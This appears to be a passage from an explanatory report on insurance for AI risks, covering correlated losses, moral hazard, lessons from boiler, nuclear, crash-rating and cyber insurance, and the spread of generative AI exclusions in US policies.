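Insurers depend on most of their customers not having a loss in any given year. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $10 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year, whether the losses are independent or all come from one shared cause. But independent losses would rarely exceed a few in a year, while a shared cause creates a 1 per cent chance that all 100 customers have a loss in the same year, for a total of $1 billion.

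| | Independent losses | Losses tied together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | About 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $50 million | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing $1 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |
| Standard deviation of the total | About $10 million | About $100 million |

An insurer with 100 customers and $50 million in reserve would almost always survive if the customers' losses were independent. If the losses all came at once, the insurer would look extremely profitable for decades, then be able to pay only five of the customers. Collecting the $1 billion needed to pay all 100 would take 65 years at $15.4 million a year in premiums, even if the insurer spent none of it.

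Selling more policies does not solve this. Xu and colleagues consider a portfolio in which, with probability q each year, a common failure such as a faulty model update affects everyone. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q) × (S − I)²

where S is the average loss per policy in a year with a common failure, and I is the average in other years. With q = 1 per cent, S = $10 million and I = 0, the standard deviation is about $1 million per policy, no matter how many policies the insurer sells. With independent losses, it would fall from about $100,000 per policy in a portfolio of 100 to about $3,000 in a portfolio of 100,000.

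Real AI losses will fall between these two extremes. Three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so thousands of policyholders could share a defect. An insurer can try to balance its customers across the three. That would help against a bad update by one company, but less against the attack strategies in the prompt-injection contest, some of which worked on models from several developers.

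Insurers can also set low limits, exclude losses that start with a model provider, or buy *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. Trout and colleagues think the danger is low or manageable for now because most deployments have narrow uses, but they expect this to change quickly. Exclusions protect the insurer, but the losses remain just as correlated. If a faulty update hit 100 retailers whose policies excluded it, all 100 would have to cover their own losses at the same time.

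### Moral hazard

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, which is called moral hazard. Suppose the retailer could pay someone $30,000 a year to approve large exports of data, which would reduce the yearly chance of a $5 million leak from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Without insurance, the retailer should hire them, because this would reduce its expected losses by $50,000 a year. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the retailer would still pay the $30,000 but the insurer would get the benefit, so the retailer would have no financial reason to hire them.

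A deductible would restore part of the incentive, but it would have to be very large. Cutting the chance of a leak by one percentage point is worth $30,000 to the retailer only if it would bear at least $3 million of the loss, which would leave only $2 million insured. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout partly agrees but replies that even small deductibles can have a large effect, because people's behaviour does not change in strict proportion to their cover.

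Other tools leave the customer with more cover. If the insurer can verify that someone approves the exports, it can reduce the premium by $77,000, well over the $30,000 that approval costs. It can also make approval a condition of cover and refuse claims from customers who ignore it, or monitor the exports directly. All these tools depend on information about what the customer does. If the insurer can't tell whether the employee reads the exports or clicks "approve" on everything, it may give a discount for checks that nobody is doing.

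Insurance can also change how criminals behave. A ransomware gang may demand more from a company it knows is insured. This is *third-party moral hazard*, and a deductible does little to prevent it, since the gang doesn't pay the deductible.

### Harm greater than a company can pay for

Some companies take too little care even without insurance. Imagine a firm worth $1 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the most the firm can lose is $1 billion, so it expects to pay

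1% × $1 billion = $10 million

If a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, it is judgment-proof for the other $19 billion. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $100 million in expected harm but save the owners only $5 million. Reducing the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion would save them nothing, because either amount would bankrupt the firm. An essay in Noema therefore concludes that liability alone does not effectively control uninsurable risks.

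The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. A firm that went bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so in this example each dollar of safety effectively costs the owners 99 cents. Trout cites research showing that this effect can matter for some firms, but it is trivial when disaster is unlikely.

Insurance could correct the incentive by making the firm pay for the risk in advance. With the same 35 per cent share for costs, full cover would cost about $308 million a year, and halving the chance of disaster would cut that premium by about $154 million. But the firm would not choose to buy the policy, because it would pay $308 million to avoid an expected bill of $10 million. This is a central argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

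A policy with a low limit solves much less of the problem. If the insurer paid the first $2 billion and the firm lost its own $1 billion, victims would receive $3 billion of the $20 billion. An insurer can also be judgment-proof, as in the example of the 100 tied policies. Governments therefore require insurers to hold capital, and regulators can take control of an insurer if its reserves fall too low.

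### Can insurers act as regulators?

Nobody disputes that insurers sometimes reduce losses. The dispute is over whether buying insurance makes people safer than they would have been without it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can, and sometimes do, regulate behaviour better than governments. Insurers collect detailed information about accidents and lose money if they misjudge a risk. They compete for customers, so they have reason to look for precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent. They can also encourage precautions that mainly help other people. For example, a hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing other cars, but the neighbours don't reward the owner for this. An insurer that covers many cars benefits and can share the benefit with the owner, often as a 20 per cent discount.

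Abraham and Schwarcz criticised this "regulation thesis" in 2022. As Trout summarises it, the sceptics' main point is that insurers' efforts only correct a problem that insurance created. Without insurance, the retailer in our example pays someone to approve exports, and the chance of a leak is 1 per cent. It then buys full cover and stops the approvals, and the chance rises to 2 per cent. If the insurer makes approval compulsory, the chance returns to 1 per cent. This halves the insurer's expected claims, but the retailer's customers are no safer than they were without insurance.

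Competition can also discourage insurers from doing more to reduce risk. If one insurer spends $2 million learning how to prevent leaks, its rivals can copy the advice and offer the same customers lower premiums. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, add that insurers as a group benefit if risk persists, even though each one gains in the short term by reducing its own customers' risk. If the insurer kept charging 35 per cent for costs and profit, halving the retailer's expected loss would also halve the $54,000 this brings in. But cheaper cover may attract enough new customers to make up for this.

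Trout's 2025 model is meant to show when insurance reduces harm overall. It starts with how far short of ideal a company's care is before it buys insurance. If the company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse or leave them unchanged. There is room for improvement if the company is judgment-proof, overconfident, expecting a government bailout or racing its competitors. Insurance then reduces care through moral hazard and increases it through the insurer's demands and advice, so it makes people safer overall if the increase is larger.

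According to Trout, the size of that increase depends on several conditions.

| Condition | Insurers tend to prevent more harm | Insurers tend to prevent less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies | Many consumers or small firms |
| Risk | Rare catastrophes that insurers knowingly cover | Deliberate crime, fast-changing risks, or harm that appears decades later |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a *mutual*, which its policyholders own | A general insurer with little expertise in the industry |
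| Market | One or a few insurers, which keep the benefits of their safety research | Many insurers that copy one another and compete on price |
| Liability | Clear rules that make the company pay whether or not it was careless | Vague rules, or rules that depend on proving carelessness |

Trout expects insurance to achieve most against catastrophes that harm people who never dealt with the company. Customers can stop buying a product that often hurts them, which already gives the seller a reason to improve it, but outsiders have no such influence. Hugging Face was in that position when OpenAI's models broke in.

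The conditions can also conflict. A single dominant insurer can keep the benefits of its safety research. But if courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, better safety at one company can make all the others look careless, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer standards to stay low.

Both sides also accept that liability rules matter because a liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible, so it can save money by making harm less likely or by making responsibility harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That may reduce the insurer's bill, but it makes it harder for the company to learn how to prevent another attack.

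The model is a useful checklist, but it does not predict how much insurance would improve safety. Trout does not try to measure this effect and calls for a more thorough review of the evidence. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites broadly fit the model. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased harm, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from demand for AI insurance but did not pay for the research.

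Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI, and the two sides draw different lessons from it. Schwarcz and Wolff say most cyber insurers set prices mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so customers learn that better security will not reduce their premiums. They expect AI insurers to do the same. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers differ in the share of premiums they spend on claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They believe the best insurers were preventing losses as well as pricing them accurately. But an insurer could also keep claims low by choosing safe customers, which would not make anyone safer.

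Trout argues that even crude prices can help, because a company that uses more AI would pay more. Suppose an insurer charges the retailer a fixed amount for every thousand messages its agent handles, whatever safeguards the retailer has. The retailer then has a reason to use the agent less, and perhaps to keep it away from questions that a web page could answer. But the retailer has no new reason to install the stronger defence or to pay someone to approve exports.

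## Did insurers and private inspectors make earlier technologies safer?

Insurers and private inspectors have worked on dangerous new technologies since the age of steam, and accidents with most of those technologies did become rarer, but it is hard to tell why. Trout notes that American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and partly credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. But laws passed in the 1910s had already made employers pay for injuries, and machines were improving too. A falling accident rate is evidence that insurers helped only if their effect can be separated from the effects of the law and better engineering.

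| Risk | Who bore the loss | Who inspected | What they learned | What they could enforce | Evidence that they reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Owners, workers, neighbours, insurers | Insurers' engineers | Where boilers corrode and crack | Repairs, as a condition of cover | Plausible, but no clean comparison |
| Electrical fires | Householders, fire insurers | Underwriters Laboratories | Which products fail in tests | Refusal of its mark; later, building codes | Fires fell, for several reasons |
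| Car crashes | Drivers, passengers, car insurers | An institute that insurers fund | Which designs protect a dummy | Nothing except bad publicity | Good for the crashes tested |
| Reactor accidents | Insurers up to a limit, then all operators | Insurers' engineers and other operators | The state of each plant; near misses | Surcharges and loss of cover | Good on pricing, suggestive on safety |
| Terrorism | Property owners, insurers, government | Hardly anyone | Little about future attacks | Prices and exclusions | None on the number of attacks |
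| Cyberattacks | Companies, their customers, insurers | At first nobody; later, remote scanners | Little until about 2020 | Refusal of cover | Some protections go with fewer claims |

### Boilers and electrical fires

In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. A year later, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and an owner who ignored their warnings could lose cover. The company had a financial reason to inspect, because a visit cost far less than a claim for a destroyed factory.

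Boilers were also easy to learn about, since the same few faults recurred. Yet it is hard to know how many explosions the inspections prevented. Owners who bought a policy may already have been more careful, and inspectors could not find some faults. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people, because of a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. Massachusetts then passed boiler laws, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a design code about a decade after the explosion. Any later fall in explosions reflects safer joints and legal rules as well as inspection.

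Electrical equipment went through a similar sequence. Property insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because faulty wiring and appliances were starting fires they had to pay for. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and put its mark on those that passed. No law required the mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it. Another association founded by insurers wrote electrical codes, which later required certain products to have approval from UL or a similar body. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, so the insurers' original stake in the results has mostly gone.

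Trout and colleagues illustrate UL's effect on safety with a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring starts to spark. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and soon had a standard for it, and the national electrical code required the device from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

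The device probably explains only part of that fall. If it prevents half of the fires in homes that have it, it would have to be in about 54 per cent of homes to produce a 27 per cent fall (0.27 / 0.5). Electrical codes mainly govern new wiring, so the device is unlikely to have spread that far in twenty years. The number of homes also grew, so the risk per home fell by more than 27 per cent, which leaves more for other causes to explain.

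Insurers also score American towns on their fire brigades, water supplies and building codes, and charge less to insure property in towns that score well. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping building codes up to date saves $11 for every $1 spent. This is good evidence that the codes are worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many towns adopted them to improve their insurance scores.

### Crash ratings

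The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began rating cars in crash tests in 1995. It crashes a car with a dummy inside and publishes a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It cannot make manufacturers change anything, but buyers read the ratings.

According to IIHS (2025), a driver whose car did well in the original test is 46 per cent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than one whose car did poorly. This alone does not show that the test saved lives, because the cars that did well might have been built just as well without it.

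Manufacturers' response to a later test is more convincing evidence. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that by 2012 virtually every new car did well in the original test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS therefore added a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Some manufacturers strengthened only the driver's side, so IIHS introduced a passenger-side version. General progress in engineering is unlikely to have improved only one side of a car. Manufacturers were building for the test, which shows that it influenced them but also that they could neglect whatever it left out.

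Ratings from the newer test also predict deaths on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 5 per cent for cars rated marginal, though the 5 per cent could have been chance. These effects may look small because the study counted all frontal crashes, while the test imitates only one kind.

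Back-seat passengers may benefit less. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side-crash ratings and deaths among adults in the back. In crashes on the passenger's own side, about 58 per cent of these passengers died in cars with a good rating and 55 per cent in cars with a poor one. This is weak evidence against the ratings. The comparison included only 172 people in rated cars, and it covered only fatal crashes, so a car that saved everyone inside would often be missing from the data.

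IIHS estimates that its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives, based on differences in death rates between cars with good ratings and others. Since manufacturers would have made some of the improvements anyway, the tests themselves probably saved fewer. Trout also mentions insurers' contribution to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Crash ratings can explain very little of that fall, because IIHS started them only five years before the century ended.

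The effect of insurers on their own customers is harder to measure, and the results conflict. Trout's 2025 article cites research by Jin and Vasserman on drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to agree, but those who agreed also became about 30 per cent safer. The article also cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that buying car insurance makes people less careful. Insurance may therefore make drivers safer when the insurer monitors their driving and less safe when it only pays for their crashes.

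### Nuclear power

The early nuclear industry had almost no accidents to learn from, and a single one could cost more than any insurer could pay. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, made clear who would be liable, and promised government money for damage beyond the limit of that insurance. Insurers combined their capital in a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

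Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with charges on the industry. Each plant's own policy now covers about $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, these contributions could total about $15 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the other operators' reactors.

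After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, accredit training and share incident reports. The operators' mutual insurer covers damage to their plants and gives discounts for good practice. Another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), employs nuclear engineers who inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the operators' safety index. The inspectors are evidently detecting real differences in safety, but it is less clear how much they find that the regulator would have missed.

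Insurers' estimates of the risk of a reactor accident were surprisingly good. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned report at the time had put it at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The insurers may have been partly lucky, because they tend to charge extra for any risk they don't understand, which would have raised the estimate implied by their premiums. They also never priced the full cost of a disaster, because their policies capped payouts, and that cap has barely risen since 1957 after inflation.

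Trout says serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The evidence does not show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism under commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Banks often required terrorism cover as a condition of their loans, so major building projects stopped.

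The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to share their losses from a large attack. Under an extension passed in 2019, each insurer pays its own losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. If the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses, up to an overall cap. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government charges nothing for this in advance, but it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

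The backstop helped to restore the supply of insurance, as Congress intended. There is no good evidence that it made attacks rarer, and little reason to expect that it would, since insurers cannot monitor terrorists. Because the backstop charges no upfront premium, it also cannot offer a discount to owners who make their buildings safer.

Trout concludes from such cases that insurers price known risks fairly well, even when the numbers are uncertain, but fail badly with risks they have not thought of. Terrorism fits this pattern less well than Trout suggests, because American insurers had some warning and ignored it. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing the insurers' behaviour.

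### How cyber insurance began

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI insurance because both involve fast-changing software, attackers who adapt, and thousands of customers who depend on the same few suppliers.

The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average company with a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Early policies largely paid for lawsuits, so insurers had more reason to hire good lawyers than good engineers.

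In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would do much of the work of a regulator. Insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, offer discounts to customers who used them, and update their requirements every year, whereas a government might take years to write one rule.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers mostly failed to make computer networks safer. Companies did not have to report most attacks and had good reasons to hide them. Insurers relied on questionnaires, and brokers and clients pressed them to keep the process simple. An insurer that insisted on testing a customer's network could lose that customer to a rival that only asked questions.

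Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers learned too little from claims, partly because the insurers' own lawyers sometimes kept details of a victim's protections out of the record. An insurer could pay claims for hundreds of attacks without learning which protections would have stopped them.

### The ransomware shock

When ransomware surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic, which hardly anyone foresaw and which moved millions of people to poorly protected home computers. The pandemic probably made the surge worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, dates the rise in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic began.

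Trout also points out that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. That figure understates what the attacks cost insurers, because much of the loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies. An insurer can also profit without making any customer safer, if it charges enough and excludes the worst losses.

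The shock made insurers stricter. Marsh McLennan lists 12 protections that insurers began to look for, and companies that lacked any of them risked being refused cover. Some insurers also started scanning customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have spread basic protections much earlier, and lessened the surge in ransomware, if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements while competition was keeping prices low.

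### Did the required protections work?

To find out which protections mattered, Marsh McLennan matched companies' questionnaire answers with a year of claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each protection, it calculated

ratio = (chance of an incident without it) / (chance of an incident with it)

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the protection had incidents twice as often.

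| Protection | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every machine | 5.58 | 96% |
| Control of staff's administrator rights on their own computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year, to train staff | 1.76 | 89% |

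The largest ratio, 5.58, may also be the least reliable, because only 4 per cent of companies lacked secure settings. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 companies. If 2 per cent of the companies with secure settings had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean incidents at four or five of those 40. Incidents at three would give a ratio below 4.

The results for *multifactor authentication*, which requires more than a password to log in, partly support the sceptics. It was one of the three protections that insurers mentioned most. Companies that required it for remote access, administrators and their most sensitive systems had a ratio of about 1.4. Companies that required it only for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which means they had slightly more incidents than companies without this protection. A questionnaire with only a yes-or-no question about multifactor authentication would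 not have shown this difference.

The broker's later research found similar patterns. The website Shapefin reports that each 25 per cent increase in the share of computers with software to detect and respond to attacks was associated with a 10 per cent fall in the likelihood of a breach. Login methods that resist phishing were associated with a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach than other methods.

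All these figures are correlations, so they don't prove that the measures prevented incidents. For example, Marsh McLennan (2025) found that companies that rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident, but a rehearsal mainly prepares staff for what happens after an attacker gets in. It might reveal weaknesses that staff then fix, but companies that rehearse are probably also more careful in other ways. The same could be true of companies that enforce secure settings or repair flaws quickly.

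A German survey that Trout and colleagues cite has a similar problem. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent among insured businesses and by 250 per cent across the economy. Insurers may have limited the rise in their clients' losses by demanding better security, or they may have accepted only companies that already had it.

Policy renewals could provide a better test of how an insurer's requirements affect claims. If the insurer introduced a new requirement in January, customers renewing that month would face it at once, while similar customers renewing in December would not face it for nearly a year. Researchers could compare the two groups' claims in the months between.

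Schwarcz and Wolff are largely right about the market's first two decades. Since about 2020, insurers have demanded security measures that probably prevent some attacks, but nobody has shown how many attacks they prevent or how many companies would have adopted them anyway. Data on attacks have also been slow to accumulate. Major insurers did not form a company to pool their cyber data until 2021. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical industries to report attacks, but it had not taken full effect by October 2025. Cyber insurance also covers a small part of cyber losses. Trout and colleagues report that even insured businesses recover only 28 per cent of their losses from an average breach.

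### Which conditions does AI meet?

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the more successful ones tend to share certain conditions.

Frequent, measurable losses let inspectors check whether their advice works. IIHS, for example, can compare its ratings with thousands of road deaths. Some AI losses are frequent and measurable, such as those from mistaken refunds and wrong answers about fares, but losses from biased hiring and AI-assisted pandemics are not. Where accidents are rare, as in nuclear power, near misses can provide some of the missing evidence if operators report them to one another.

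Old lessons stay useful when the causes of loss are stable. A boiler inspector's knowledge of corrosion lasted a whole career, whereas ransomware gangs changed their methods faster than insurers changed their prices. The causes of AI losses are clearly not stable. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a product, using it and learning from it takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. AI insurers could therefore partly compensate by learning faster than their predecessors, although their knowledge will also go out of date sooner.

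Anaesthesia is the best example of sharing data. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to work out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment also helped. AI insurers have no comparable record yet, but they may find it easier to build one than cyber insurers did, because figures on how often a chatbot invents an answer don't help attackers or reveal personal data.

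Some evidence supports another of Trout's conditions, a concentrated insurance market. ANI has a monopoly on part of the nuclear market, and Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopolies invest more in preventing losses. For now, AI insurance is becoming less concentrated, with several start-ups and large general insurers competing for business.

Insurers can influence companies by refusing cover only if those companies need it. A young company selling AI agents may be unable to sell to businesses without proof of insurance. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, so a refusal would worry them much less. AI therefore resembles the successful cases more where an ordinary business suffers routine losses than where a giant developer could cause a disaster.

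An insurer that refuses cover also needs to give the customer a way to qualify. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that insurers are currently regulating AI "by withdrawal", excluding it instead of setting standards that would make it insurable. A manufacturer that failed a UL test could look up the standard, fix its product and try again, but a company whose insurer excludes AI has no such standard to meet.

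## Which AI risks do insurers cover today, and which do they refuse?

Most insurers have not yet taken a clear position on AI. According to Trout and colleagues, the vast majority of losses that AI agents could cause fall under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, which is called *silent cover*. Some policies now contain an *exclusion*, wording that removes AI losses from cover. A few offer *affirmative cover*, which explicitly insures AI losses.

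Suppose the retailer's refund agent wrongly tells a customer that her laptop battery is not part of a safety recall, and she sues the retailer after the battery sets fire to her kitchen. If the retailer's liability policy does not mention AI, the insurer may treat the agent's mistake like a clerk's and pay, or it may dispute the claim. If the policy has an AI exclusion, the insurer has a reason to refuse. An affirmative AI policy would help only if it covered fire damage as well as wrong answers.

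### A map of 55 threats

In May 2026, Leung and colleagues tried to map which insurance covers which AI threats. They compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance items: 14 products that advertise AI cover, six traditional kinds of insurance such as cyber and crime, and six sets of exclusions. Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 pairs from public documents, with AI models helping to find sources. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

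| Insurer's public position | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None, or too little evidence | 969 | – |

These figures do not mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. The study included more than half of its 26 items because they advertise AI cover, so a high affirmative share was likely. Four products account for 137 of the 243 affirmative pairs. Each item also counts equally, so a start-up's policy with a handful of customers has the same weight as a standard exclusion that any American insurer could adopt.

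The study also measured insurers' public statements, not the terms of their contracts or the claims they have paid. If a product's web page named "hallucination", a model's tendency to invent facts, the coders marked that threat as covered. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that checking the contracts would leave far fewer affirmative pairs, and they treat 52.7 per cent as an upper limit.

They then sorted the threats into four tiers.

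| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirmatively insured | Invented answers, copyright infringement, bias, gradual loss of accuracy | Losses are mostly separate accidents of limited size |
| 2. Silent | Staff using AI tools without permission; attacks that run up a victim's computing bill | Older policies may or may not pay |
| 3. Excluded | AI-generated building designs, under some architects' and engineers' policies | Particular insurers choose not to carry the risk |
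| 4. Outside ordinary insurance | The "lethal trifecta"; lying to investors about AI; failure of a widely shared model | Each breaks a basic condition of insurance |

The fourth tier combines three different problems. A company whose agent has the lethal trifecta should first redesign it, for example by stopping it from emailing unknown addresses. Insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate lies, about AI or anything else. Only the failure of a shared model is a new problem for insurers.

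The tiers overlap more than the table suggests. Eight products are marketed as covering invented answers, yet the exclusions for architects and engineers cite high rates of invented answers as the reason for refusing cover. Whether a retailer is insured against answers its AI agent invents therefore depends mainly on which policy it bought.

### How far have exclusions spread?

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO's optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance came into use in January 2026. Most businesses buy this insurance to cover injuries to other people and damage to other people's property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", such as libel or copying someone's advertisement.

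Insurance Journal (2026) describes three forms that exclude harm arising out of generative AI from cover. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension plans. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Crawford, 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*), which could include an email spam filter. The exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that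 someone else's content came from AI.

An insurer usually has to file a new form with each state's regulator. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of these filings by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

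That headline mistakenly equates filings with policies. One form filed in 49 states and the District of Columbia would make 50 records, so 48 such forms could account for all 2,369. An insurer might then attach a single form to a million policies or to none. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents, describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may never use. It also reports that seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the generative AI filings between January and late April.

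In July, a Verisk executive who had helped to write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Nobody has published the share of policies that now contain an exclusion, which is the figure that matters most to policyholders.

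Regulators had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the AI exclusions by April, usually because the wording was too broad or did not define AI properly. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

### What "arising out of AI" might mean

The broadest ISO form excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

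In the battery case, the retailer's insurer could argue that the fire arose out of the agent's answer, because the customer would otherwise have stopped using the laptop. The retailer could reply that the fire arose out of a faulty battery, and that the customer might have ignored the recall anyway. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, which favours the insurer, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

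The definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition in the ISO form includes systems trained on data that can create "content or responses". Lyons describes a camera system on a production line that passes thousands of defective parts before anyone notices. The system produces no text or images, but an insurer could call each pass or fail a response.

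Leung and colleagues cautiously counted the ISO forms as excluding only three of their 55 threats, but they expect the forms to apply much more broadly in practice. According to Insurance Journal, no leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret AI exclusions.

In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Doyle wanted insurers to look more closely at how AI changes each risk, given "very limited claim activity to date". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, added that AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of many losses.

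Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping that cover broad, but Studer's point is still a good one. If AI soon plays some part in most office work, an exclusion for anything arising out of AI could remove much of the cover a business thought it had.

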